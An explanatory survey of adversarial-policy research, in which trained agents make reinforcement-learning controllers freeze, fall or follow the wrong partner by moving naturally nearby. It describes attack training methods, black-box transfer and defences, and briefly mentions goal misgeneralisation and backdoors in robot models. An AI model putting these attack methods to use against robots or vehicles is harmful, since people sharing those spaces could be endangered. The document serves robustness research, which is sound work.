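# Adversarial agents that exploit learned controllers through natural behaviour in shared environments

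## How another agent's behaviour reaches a learned controller

A learned controller is software, usually a neural network, that controls a machine using rules learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Many of the robots, vehicles and simulated bodies that use such controllers share their surroundings with other agents, such as people, other robots and other drivers. Another agent can make a controller fail by behaving in a physically possible way that the controller handles badly, without altering the controller's software, sensors or machinery. Researchers have studied this weakness since about 2019, mostly in simulation and under the name "adversarial policies".

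Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a robot that picks up two boxes and puts them on a cart. A person walks about on the other side of a road that neither may cross, so the person cannot block the robot, push it or take its boxes. When the person wanders at random, the robot does its job almost perfectly. When the person loiters near one corner of the map, the robot stops on its way to the second box and stays there until time runs out. The rules allow the person to stand in that corner, and the robot's information about the scene is complete and correct throughout.

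### From observation to action

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard description of such a system as a loop. At each step the controller receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of positions and speeds. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, selects an action. The world changes, partly because of that action, and a new observation arrives. The designer assigns a number, the reward, to what happens, such as a point for each box on the cart and a small deduction for each step. The total reward over one run of the task, called an episode, is the return. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high return by trial and error. The training program runs the policy many times and adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely.

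Training of this kind corrects the policy only in situations that occur during training. The network also produces an output in situations that never occurred, but no reward has tested that output. Situations unlike those in training are called out-of-distribution. In many of them the policy happens to respond sensibly, but in some its response does a great deal of harm. Another agent can bring about these harmful situations, because its position and movements are part of what the controller observes. For example, a person who walks to a corner changes a few of the numbers that enter the network. The result is a natural observation, meaning one produced by real events in the environment rather than by tampering with sensors or data.

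### A game with one player frozen

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, whose adversaries beat simulated humanoids in some contests without ever standing up, gave this situation its mathematical form. They call the controller under attack the victim and the agent that tries to make it fail the adversary. Together the two play a two-player Markov game:

$$M = (S,\ (A_\alpha, A_\nu),\ T,\ (R_\alpha, R_\nu)).$$

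Here $S$ is the set of states, each a full description of the world at one step. $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions available to the adversary and the victim. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and both players' actions. $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are the two players' rewards, and each may depend on both players' actions. Each player tries to maximise its own return, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count a little less.

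The adversary's task is difficult because the next state depends partly on the victim's action, which the adversary does not choose. If the victim is learning too, the effect of the same move in the same state can change over time. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treating the other players as part of the environment is correct when their policies are fixed, but not when everyone is learning at once.

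So suppose the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed. In state $s$ the victim takes action $a_\nu$ with probability $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$, and that probability never changes. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives a transition function that depends only on the state and on the adversary's own action:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

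The same averaging works for the adversary's reward:

$$r_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)\, R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s').$$

With its policy fixed, the victim is part of the environment's dynamics, like friction or the slope of the floor. The adversary therefore faces a Markov decision process with one set of states, one set of actions, one transition function and one reward, which is the problem reinforcement learning solves for a single learner. Standard algorithms can search for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_\alpha(s_t, a_t)$, and the policy they find is the adversarial policy. This reduction requires the state to include everything the victim's action depends on, including any memory its network carries from step to step.

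Gleave and colleagues justify freezing the victim by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. This practice is sensible, but it also gives the adversary a fixed target.

The adversary does not need the formula for $T_\alpha$ or access to the victim's network weights or sensors, because it can learn by trial and error what the victim does. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets nearly the same terms, with a fixed victim whose parameters are unknown and an attacker that can influence it only through its own actions. The adversary does need many episodes with the victim, or with something that behaves like it. It also needs to know when the victim is failing, since otherwise it has no reward to learn from. As *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against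 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, most studies tacitly provide this information by letting the adversary see the whole environment, including the victim's progress on its task. That is reasonable in a wrestling match, where both wrestlers can see who has fallen. But a stranger in a warehouse cannot read a robot's job list, and the owner of a physical robot is unlikely to lend it out for a few million trials. "Black-box" attacks therefore still depend on access that is easier to get in a simulator than at a working site.

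An older kind of attack alters the sensor data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took networks that played Atari video games and slightly altered each screen image they received, shifting every pixel in the direction that would most disturb the choice of action. In many cases a shift of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more, although the altered image was indistinguishable from the original in ordinary 8-bit encoding. Such an attacker must be able to change the data between camera and network, and can feed in images that no real scene would produce. Pedestrians, as Gleave and colleagues note, cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Their influence is narrower but harder to screen out, because a check for corrupted data will find nothing wrong. Research still focuses mainly on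 the older kind of attack. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list several dozen attacks on robot control, most of which alter states, images or language instructions, and only a few of which act through another agent.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Consider an invented robot that works for 1,000 steps per episode and earns one point for each step in which it gets something done. It has a single flaw: it stalls whenever a coworker is in one particular corner cell, and recovers as soon as the coworker leaves. Ordinary coworkers spend 0.5% of their time in that cell. The robot's average return is then

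$$0.995 \times 1{,}000 = 995,$$

a loss of five points. If returns vary by ten points from one episode to the next for other reasons, nobody will notice. The loss may not even appear. Suppose coworkers visit the corner in only one episode out of twenty, at random, and stay for 100 steps. The average is still 995, but a batch of ten test episodes has about a 60% chance of containing no visit at all.

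Now let a coworker start in the corner and stay there. The return is zero.

The two figures describe the same robot, first with ordinary coworkers and then with the worst coworker it could meet. An adversary that earns a point for every stalled step gains nothing from the other 99.5% of cases. During early, random exploration, it will occupy the corner for perhaps five steps in an episode and collect five points, and from then on training will push it towards that cell.

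Exploitability puts a number on this weakness. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, work with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Let $v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's expected return when the two policies meet, and let $v^*$ be the value of the game, the most that the best possible victim could guarantee against any opponent. The exploitability of a fixed policy is

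$$v^* - \min_{\pi_\alpha} v(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

A robot that ignored the coworker would collect 1,000 points whatever the coworker did, so $v^* = 1{,}000$, and the exploitability of the flawed robot is $1{,}000 - 0 = 1{,}000$. Subtracting from $v^*$ excludes losses that even the best policy could not prevent. If a coworker could slow any robot by standing in a narrow aisle, so that even the best policy could guarantee only 600 points, the flawed robot's exploitability would be 600, because no policy could guarantee the other 400.

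A policy can earn a good return against one opponent and still have a bad worst case, even when that opponent is not especially weak. Garrido-Merchán analyses a small two-state game whose value to the first player is 4.74. One fixed policy earns that player 6.71 against a particular fixed opponent, more than the game's value, because the opponent is not responding as well as it could. Against a perfect response, the same policy earns −1.26, so its exploitability is exactly 6.

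Nobody can compute the minimum in the formula for large environments, so researchers train an adversary to push the victim's return as low as it can. The true worst case is at least as bad as the loss this adversary causes. But an adversary that finds no weakness doesn't prove the victim is robust, because it may have had too little training or explored the wrong part of the space.

Exploitability also doesn't distinguish a player with one weakness from a player who always loses. In Timbers and colleagues' chess example, a strong player who loses to one clever line of play and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, since each has an opponent who always wins. In the same way, the robot with the bad corner scores no better than a robot that never moves. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it succeeds, which would distinguish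 the two. The definition further assumes that the game is zero-sum. Traffic, for instance, is general-sum, because one driver's loss need not be another's gain, and a crash usually harms both.

### What the victim does when it fails

A return of zero can result from any of three kinds of harm. The mildest is stopping or delay. The loading robot only lost work this way, but a vehicle that halts in a fast lane also endangers people. The second is physical damage from a collision or fall, which can happen within a second, before any supervisor can react. The third, misdirection, is harder to notice because the victim keeps moving smoothly and appears competent while heading to the wrong place or following the wrong partner.

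A misdirected controller may have lost its competence, as happens in most failures, so that its actions in the unfamiliar situation achieve nothing in particular. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an "expert" bot was often present and visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's observations upside down, it lost competence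 and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included its past rewards, which it could have used to detect the mistake.

The anti-expert only moved about, so everything the agent observed was natural. Its route was fixed and no one had trained it against the agent, so a partner can misdirect a controller without any search for the controller's weak points. Misdirection can also do more harm than a loss of competence, because an agent that competently serves the wrong goal can incur large losses, while one that has lost its competence tends to collect roughly nothing.

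In practice, lost competence and goal misgeneralisation are hard to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that outside the laboratory a wrong goal often produces incompetent behaviour as well. The loading robot's network may have no useful response to a person in the corner, or it may have learned something like a rule to wait, but the robot stands still in both cases. Shah and colleagues offer a provisional test: a system still has a capability if a little further tuning makes it perform the task well. Calling the freeze goal misgeneralisation would require showing that the robot passes this test and identifying a goal that standing still serves. Lim and Soh did neither in their experiment, so lost competence is the safer description.

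## Simulated humanoids beaten by an opponent that never stands up

The first experiment with adversarial policies used victims that other people had trained. Researchers at OpenAI had built several contests between simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and they published the trained contestants in 2018. Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked these networks unchanged. Gleave told the podcast AXRP (2020) that this seemed fairer, because nobody could then blame the result on mistakes the attackers had made in training the victims.

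### The contests and the victims

In You Shall Not Pass, two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts, and otherwise the goalie wins, provided it has stayed near the goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids share a round arena, and one wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies.

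Each contestant observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's joints. An opponent that never touches the victim can therefore influence it only by how it positions its body.

The OpenAI team trained the contestants by self-play, in which a policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself or its training partner. Each contestant faced randomly chosen older versions of its partner for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Training entirely against opponents that were trying to win should have made the contestants hard to exploit. In a zero-sum game, ideal self-play ends at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that an adversary can't exploit a victim that plays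 such an equilibrium. Any large gain by an adversary would therefore prove that self-play had not reached one.

### Training the adversary

Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary against the frozen victim with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. In this experiment, moving an action's probability more than 20% above or below its previous value did not improve the training objective any further.

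The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, with no credit for blocking, standing up or disturbing the victim. It started as a random network and trained for 20 million time steps, between 1.5% and 3% as many as the victims. One run took about eight hours on four processor cores, although the researchers also used many runs to search for good training settings.

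Gleave had expected the attack to fail. The adversary had no easier opponents to practise on, and a randomly moving body hardly ever beats a competent victim, so at first it had almost no wins to learn from. Gleave said on AXRP that the attack exists because his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying.

### What the adversaries achieved

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the blocker that had trained alongside the runner. The adversary drops to the ground and stays there with its limbs contorted, and the runner falls over without being touched.

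The table shows the percentage of episodes that the victim's opponent won. The first two columns follow Gleave and colleagues' slides on the work. The last column covers one opponent that moves at random and another that applies no force to its joints.

| Contest | Normal opponent | Adversary | Random or limp opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | up to 30–50% |
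| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

The adversarial goalie also lies on the ground and doesn't try to save the ball. The kicker often fails to kick it and sometimes falls. The gain over a normal goalie is smaller here, partly because the normal goalie already won four times out of five.

Sumo was harder for the adversary, because a wrestler that falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. In 88% of episodes against one of the three victims, the victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of episodes, fewer than normal opponents did, though it is still odd that a wrestler that only kneels came close to one trained to fight.

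In both contests where the adversary excelled, it played the side that wins by default. The goalie wins if the kicker doesn't score, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't reach the finish line, so the adversary only had to make its victim malfunction. An adversarial kicker would have to disable the goalie, get back on its feet and then score. In early trials the goalie worked better as the adversary, and Gleave told AXRP that the team had not gone back to the kicker after improving its method. He suspected that a winning adversarial policy for the kicker exists but is much harder to train.

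The headline 86% win rate also rests on a single victim, because OpenAI had published only one runner for You Shall Not Pass. The adversary was the best of five training runs. Each win rate comes from 1,000 episodes, so the sampling error on 86% is about one percentage point, but the figure measures only that runner's weakness. The three kickers and three wrestlers better show how much such weaknesses vary, and among the wrestlers they varied a lot.

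### Blindfolding the victim

An adversary lying on the ground might still win by getting in the victim's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a masked victim, which kept all its original network weights but received a fixed, typical starting position in place of the adversary's actual joint positions.

The masked runner won 99% of its episodes against the adversary, while the sighted runner won 14%. The adversary's body was still in the simulation and could have obstructed either runner, so the sighted runner's losses came from what it observed, not from obstruction.

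The masked runner's success also shows that this opponent was easy to beat, since the runner only had to keep running as if the blocker were still standing in its starting position. Masking does not fix the problem, though, because a normal blocker won 78% of episodes against the masked runner, up from 47% against the unmasked one. The other contests showed the same trend, but less strongly.

Observing its opponent therefore helped the runner against a normal blocker but badly hurt it against the adversary. The trained network couldn't disregard unhelpful information, whereas an ideal reasoner always can, and so is never worse off for having more.

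### Whether strangeness is enough

The runner had presumably never met a blocker that lay down and twisted its limbs, and this unfamiliarity alone could explain its failure. The random and limp opponents test this explanation because both are also far from anything the victims met in training. Gleave told AXRP that the random one looks much like the adversary to a human viewer.

The clearest evidence comes from You Shall Not Pass, where a blocker can collapse and still win. Even so, the random and limp blockers won less than 1% of episodes. The runner almost always coped with these strange opponents, and failed only against the particular behaviour that a blocker had learned through training.

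The equally low figure in Sumo is much weaker evidence, because a random or limp wrestler soon falls and, under the rules, loses if the victim is still standing. These opponents would have lost to almost any victim that could keep its balance, however it reacted to seeing them.

The Kick and Defend results partly support the idea that unfamiliar observations alone can make a victim fail. Goalies that did nothing purposeful won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. Some of these wins may be ordinary missed shots, and others may come from an unfamiliar sight throwing the kicker off, but the win rates don't distinguish the two. The adversarial goalie still won far more often, at 93%. Gleave and colleagues conclude that their adversaries do produce out-of-distribution observations, but that this isn't sufficient to explain their success. The evidence supports that conclusion well for the runner,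 but unfamiliarity alone may explain a fair share of the kickers' failures.

The runner thus shows the gap between average and worst-case loss in a trained network. In tests against randomly moving blockers, it would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had also pushed one of the victims with random forces, and Gleave reports that it withstood them well.

### What self-play had missed

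A game is transitive if its policies can be ranked so that each beats all those below it. Penalty shootouts and sumo look roughly transitive, since professionals reliably beat amateurs, but the results with masked victims show that You Shall Not Pass is not. The adversary beats the runner, the runner beats its normal opponent, the normal opponent beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. As in rock-paper-scissors, no policy is best against all the others. The runner beats its normal opponent only about 52% of the time, but the other results are lopsided enough to rule out a simple ranking.

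Self-play relies on something close to transitivity. A policy that learns to beat its latest opponent makes lasting progress only if it still beats the earlier ones. Otherwise, training can cycle through the same strategies or settle where neither player can improve by making small changes to its policy.

Gleave and colleagues found evidence of the second outcome. They took a normal opponent from self-play and trained it further against the frozen victim, using the method that had produced the adversaries. It already won many of its episodes, but it didn't improve. The pair had reached a local equilibrium, in which small changes to the opponent's policy gain nothing. The adversaries started from random networks far from that equilibrium, and some of them found policies that won much more often. Two agents that train together can also both miss a weakness, because neither is rewarded for fixing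 one that the other never exploits.

Researchers training humanoids to box have since had the same difficulty. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, report that fighters trained only against their opponent's latest policy kept cycling through strategies and forgetting earlier ones. Their system, which also learns an average of its past strategies, beat those fighters in 76% of simulated bouts. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *X-Box*, instead keep a population of separate policies. In each round they train a new policy to beat a frozen mixture of opponents, then add it to the population. Each round therefore closely resembles the attack on the runner, except that the defenders carry it out during training. Gleave and colleagues recommended this kind of training in their original paper.

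### Fewer joints to watch

An adversary with more joints can arrange its body in more ways, and so can vary the victim's observations more. Research on image classifiers had suggested that inputs with more dimensions are easier to attack. Gleave and colleagues tested for the same effect by comparing two sumo environments. Their adversaries did much worse in Sumo Ants, where they controlled 15 dimensions of the victim's observations, than in Sumo Humans, where they controlled 24.

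This fits the hypothesis, but the two bodies differ in more than their number of joints. As Gleave explained on AXRP, a simulated ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and stays upright even if it applies constant force to its joints. A humanoid has to balance all the time. An opponent that disrupts both controllers equally may therefore make the humanoid fall while the ant stays standing, and falling decides the match in sumo.

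The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested matching an ant adversary against a humanoid victim, which would reduce the number of dimensions while leaving the victim just as easy to topple. Gleave liked the idea, but OpenAI hadn't published victims trained for such a match. Comparing only humanoids with ants can't show whether the ants were protected by having fewer dimensions or by being harder to topple.

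### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also examined the activations of the victims' networks, the numbers that their internal units produce at each step. They recorded two layers of 64 units, which gives a list $x$ of 128 numbers per step. To describe what is normal for a victim, they took 20,000 steps of play against one normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

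$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\ \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Each of the 20 clouds has a centre $\mu_k$, a shape $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1. A low $p(x)$ means the network is in a state it rarely or never entered against the normal opponent.

The adversaries produced the least likely activations. In most cases, normal opponents that the model had not been fitted to produced activations almost as likely as those from the original opponent. So the adversary pushes the victim's network into unusual internal states, as one would expect if it works through what the victim observes.

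Unusual activations don't explain the failure by themselves. The random opponent produced activations only slightly more likely than those the adversary produced, but the runner beat it almost every time. In Sumo Humans, some normal wrestlers produced activations as unlikely as those the random opponent produced. A detector that flagged low $p(x)$ would catch the adversary, but it would also flag harmless unfamiliar opponents and ordinary opponents with a different style.

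The researchers also plotted one kicker's activations with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. The points from games against the adversary lay apart from the others and were more widely scattered than those from games against the random opponent. The researchers chose the map's main setting because it gave the clearest picture, so the map is better treated as an illustration than as a separate test.

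Gleave guessed on AXRP that a kicker may learn to predict which way a goalie will dive from the way it faces, and shift its step accordingly. The shift is small and useful against normal goalies, but a goalie in an extreme position could make it so large that the kicker loses its balance. This would explain why random flailing has less effect, since it seldom pushes one feature to an extreme. Nobody had traced such a feature through the network, however, and Gleave said the team didn't understand the mechanism well.

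### Retraining against a known adversary

The obvious fix is to train the victim against the opponent that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried this by training two versions of the runner for another 20 million time steps each. One trained only against the adversary, while the other faced the adversary in half of its episodes and its normal opponent in the rest.

Both versions cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The runner that had trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. The one with mixed training kept most of its skill, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues take this loss of skill as a hint that the original runner relied on features of its opponent that are informative in normal play but easy to manipulate.

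The researchers then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. In the example on the researchers' slides, the new adversary won 88% of episodes against the retrained runner and 76% against the original runner. Success against a victim that the adversary never trained against, as with the original runner here, is called transfer.

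The new adversaries won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner had become meaningfully more robust. This is partly convincing, because lying across the runner's path is closer to real blocking than writhing at a distance. But the runner lost just as often as before, because retraining had removed the weakness that the first adversary exploited and left another that was equally damaging. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) later found the same pattern in the board game Go.

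### Newer robot policies

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and published attacks on these models mainly use patches, objects and wording. In the May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, the few attacks on robot control that act through another agent target small simulated controllers, not these models. Newer work on adversarial opponents has often kept to the old games too, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* still uses humanoid sumo. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) comes a little closer to a moving opponent, using a specially designed object that moves while a camera-guided robot works, but the object doesn't learn how to move. In *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), three well-placed obstacles reduce the success rate of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, to zero by taking up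 space that the robot's arm needs, so masking them would not help. As late as November 2026, *One Patch, Many Policies* summed up the attacks on instruction-following robots as language manipulation, visual perturbations and backdoors hidden in the model. The boxing humanoids are the nearest successors to the runner and the kicker, since they train against moving opponents. X-Box beat RoboStriker in 97.6% of 16,384 simulated bouts, mostly because RoboStriker's fighter fell. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a design in which one policy must keep its balance and fight at the same time, but without a masked fighter for comparison, nobody can tell how many of the falls came from confusion and how many from punches. When they tried their policies on physical robots, none fell in 18 bouts. Neither boxing team reports running the test that the runner failed, in which a new adversary is trained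 against the finished, frozen policy.

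## A loading robot stopped by a bystander it never touches

Lim and Soh's simulated loading robot is a simpler case than the simulated humanoids, which had to track many changing joint positions and could in principle have been tripped by a fallen opponent as well as confused by it. The robot receives an exact description of a simple scene in about a dozen numbers. A road separates it from the human, so the two cannot touch, and no masking test is needed to show that the harm comes from what the robot observes.

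### The loading task

At each step, the robot and the human can each move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with something nearby, such as a box or the cart. The robot can carry only one box at a time. Each observation lists the coordinates of the robot, the human, the two boxes and the cart, and the number of boxes each agent is holding. Three of these twelve numbers describe the human and are irrelevant to the robot's job.

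The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 more for placing it on the cart, and it loses 0.005 points for every step. An episode ends when both boxes are on the cart or after 500 steps, so the robot can earn at most 6 points minus the step penalties.

Lim and Soh trained five robots that differed only in their random seeds, which determine chance events such as the network's starting weights. Each robot used a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 800,000 steps with PPO, the algorithm also used to train the humanoid adversaries. The only other agent present was a human who picked every action at random. Lim and Soh then trained three adversarial humans against each finished robot, also with PPO and for 800,000 steps, and rewarded them with the negative of the robot's reward. Relative to their victims, these adversaries trained for far longer than the humanoid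 adversaries had.

### What a freeze costs

Lim and Soh ran each pairing 30 times. With the random human, every robot came close to the maximum return in every run. Robots did far worse with at least one of their own three adversaries, and mean returns fell by up to 126%. Most of the loss came from the robot freezing while the human loitered near the edge of the map. The exact number of vulnerable robots is unclear because Lim and Soh refer to "all three robots" when reporting these results, although they trained five.

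The return can fall by more than 100% because a robot that stands still keeps accumulating the time penalty. Over a full episode, this penalty totals 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 points, and the return also depends on how far the robot got before it stopped.

| Where the robot stops for good | Points earned | Return after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before picking up a box | 0 | −2.5 |
| Carrying the first box | 1 | −1.5 |
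| After delivering the first box | 3 | 0.5 |
| Carrying the second box | 4 | 1.5 |

Successful robots of this kind average about 5.57 points, so they finish in roughly (6 − 5.57) / 0.005 = 86 steps. A 126% drop from that score leaves about −1.45, almost exactly the return of a robot that picks up one box and never delivers it. The same mean could also come from a mix of runs, such as some with no pick-up and others with one delivery.

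In the one failure that Lim and Soh illustrate, the robot froze on its way to the second box. It can hold only one box at a time, so it must already have delivered the first. Its return would be 0.5, a fall of 91%. The worst-affected robot did even worse, so it must have stopped earlier in many of its runs.

The freeze may last so long because the robot's network has no memory and chooses each action from the current observation alone. If the robot stays put and the human barely moves, the next observation is almost the same as the last and leads to the same useless choice. Lim and Soh did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the adversary has to find the harmful place and stay there, because a human who wandered off would change the observation and break the repetition.

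### Adversaries trained on other robots

Lim and Soh also paired each robot with adversaries that had trained against the other four. Some of these adversaries did a lot of damage. One trained on the fourth robot lowered the third robot's mean return by 6.05 points, to about −0.5. No single row of the table gives that figure, so the runs must have ended in different ways. For example, the mean would be exactly −0.5 if the robot stopped while holding the first box in half of the runs and after delivering it in the other half.

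The same adversary hurt the second robot more than an adversary trained against that robot did. Training directly against a victim therefore does not always reveal its worst weakness, even on a small map with as many training steps as the victim had. A developer who tested the second robot only with adversaries trained against it might have underestimated how badly it could fail.

Lim and Soh conclude that an attacker may not need access to the robot it wants to stop. That was true of their five robots, but all five had the same map, rewards, network design, training algorithm and random human. If the human's habits during training left certain places unvisited, all five would have had the same gap in their experience, and an adversary that found it in one would succeed with others. Damage still varied a lot from robot to robot. An attacker without access to a company's loading robot would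 have to reproduce its training closely enough to create the same gap, and the experiment does not show how closely.

### An input the network never learned to ignore

The simplest way for a network to ignore the human is at its first layer, where each of the 64 units adds up the inputs $x_j$, each multiplied by a weight $W_{ij}$. The total weight on input $j$ is

$$\lVert W_{\cdot j} \rVert_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} |W_{ij}|.$$

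If this sum were zero for both of the human's coordinates, the human's movements could not affect the robot. Lim and Soh tracked these sums during training and found that they did not approach zero.

Training did little to shrink the weights applied to the human's coordinates. They start at random values, and the settings Lim and Soh list include no penalty for large weights. While the human stays in the usual area, its coordinates vary little, and the rest of the network can compensate for their effect. When the human stands somewhere unusual, the same weights multiply an unusual number, and the compensation may fail.

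*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) offers a related explanation for why some learners struggle with irrelevant inputs. A large enough policy could learn to ignore them, but with limited training it can rely too much on inputs that happen to vary with the state or with progress through the episode. A wandering human's position could be such an input, since the human tends to get farther from its starting point as the robot's work advances. The paper proposes identifying which inputs the learner's actions can influence and masking the rest. That would solve the loading robot's problem, but it would be dangerous for a robot whose bystanders can step into its path.

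### Training with a human who covers the map

Lim and Soh suspected that the adversaries were exploiting observations the robots had never met in training. The random human rarely got far. It moves on about two steps in three, and its moves largely cancel out, so in the 86 steps that a competent robot needs, its typical distance from its starting point is only

$$\sqrt{86 \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 7.6 \text{ moves}.$$

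They therefore trained five new robots with a human who picks a random direction, keeps to it for 5 to 15 steps, and then picks another. The average run lasts 10 steps, and the average of its squared length is 110, so the squared distance grows by about 11 per step. Leaving aside the edges of the map, this walker typically gets

$$\sqrt{86 \times 11} \approx 31 \text{ moves}$$

from its start in the same time, four times as far. Lim and Soh's maps of where the two humans went show the difference clearly.

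The new robots hardly failed. Lim and Soh tested each of the five with 15 adversaries, and in 72 of the 75 pairings the mean return was between 5.52 and 5.60. The other three means were 5.27, 5.38 and 5.43. If each mean covers 30 runs, as in the earlier tests, one or two frozen runs would cause dips of about this size. Slower work could also explain them, so the means alone can't show whether the freeze had disappeared completely.

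This is good evidence that the human's movements during training caused the weakness, because the robots' training otherwise stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the cause was how much of the map the human covered. The new walker also moves in long straight runs, and presumably keeps pushing against the edge of the map until a run ends. It may therefore have given the robots practice with a human who stays in a corner, as well as with one who passes through. Lim and Soh do not report how often either human visited the places where the robots froze. Training the robots with a human who starts each episode at a random point but moves as aimlessly as the original one would help separate the two explanations.

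The new robots were robust even though the total weight on the human's coordinates did not fall to zero in them either. Sensitivity at the first layer is therefore not enough to cause a freeze. Lim and Soh hypothesize that broad experience taught the later layers to respond correctly wherever the human stood, but they leave the cause open.

It is also unclear whether the new robots faced newly trained adversaries or the old ones. This matters because the retrained humanoid runner held off its old adversary but not a new one. If the loading robots faced only old adversaries, their success shows that the known weakness was gone, but it is much weaker evidence that they had no others.

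Even if the remedy is complete here, it depends on having few situations to cover. Dividing each of the human's two coordinates into ten intervals gives 100 positions. Dividing each of the 24 numbers that a humanoid wrestler controlled in the same way would give $10^{24}$ combinations. Lim and Soh themselves doubt that training partners can cover the observations in more complex settings.

### Neural networks or PPO

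Lim and Soh end by asking whether the fault lies in neural network policies generally or in some peculiarity of PPO. The closest later work on irrelevant inputs is by Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*. Their adversary can only attach a message $m$ to what the victim observes, and the message changes neither the rewards nor what happens next:

$$P(s' \mid s, m, a) = P(s' \mid s, m', a) \quad \text{for all } m, m'.$$

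The human in the loading task has the same kind of influence, since the human's position does not affect the boxes. In the cheap-talk experiments, however, the adversary was already present while the victim learned. PPO victims that learned simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, did far worse with the adversary's messages than with random or constant ones.

Lu and colleagues also prove that such messages cannot harm the training of a victim that stores its policy as a table with a separate entry for every combination of state and message, provided that each state's entries start out the same for every message. Updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but a network uses the same weights for all situations, so a correction for one can worsen its response to another. In this setting, the adversary can harm training only through that interference.

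A table would probably have made the loading robot perform worse. If a human stood somewhere no human had stood during training, the robot would reach an entry that training had never updated, and its action there would be arbitrary. The proof covers interference during learning, but the loading robot's failure seems to have come from poor generalisation to new observations afterwards.

The retraining result fits better with another comparison by Lu and colleagues, in which the adversary kept changing its messages while the victim was learning, and the victim learned to ignore the channel. The robot may likewise learn to ignore a human who wanders all over the map, because the human's position soon stops predicting anything useful.

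Other evidence suggests that PPO is unlikely to be the only cause. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) studies policies that learn by copying demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. In ordinary use, with no adversary, a standard policy's error on one task rose from 0.5 to 7.4 when irrelevant dimensions were added to the state, increasing the total from 8 to 32. An added training term that discourages reliance on irrelevant inputs limited the rise to between 0.2 and 0.9. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* did test trained bystanders, against victims that had learned with methods that estimate the value of each action, a different family from PPO. But those bystanders shared the victims' space and could affect more than the victims' observations. Irrelevant inputs therefore impair other kinds of learner too,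 though no one has yet shown a freeze caused purely by observation in a loading task without PPO.

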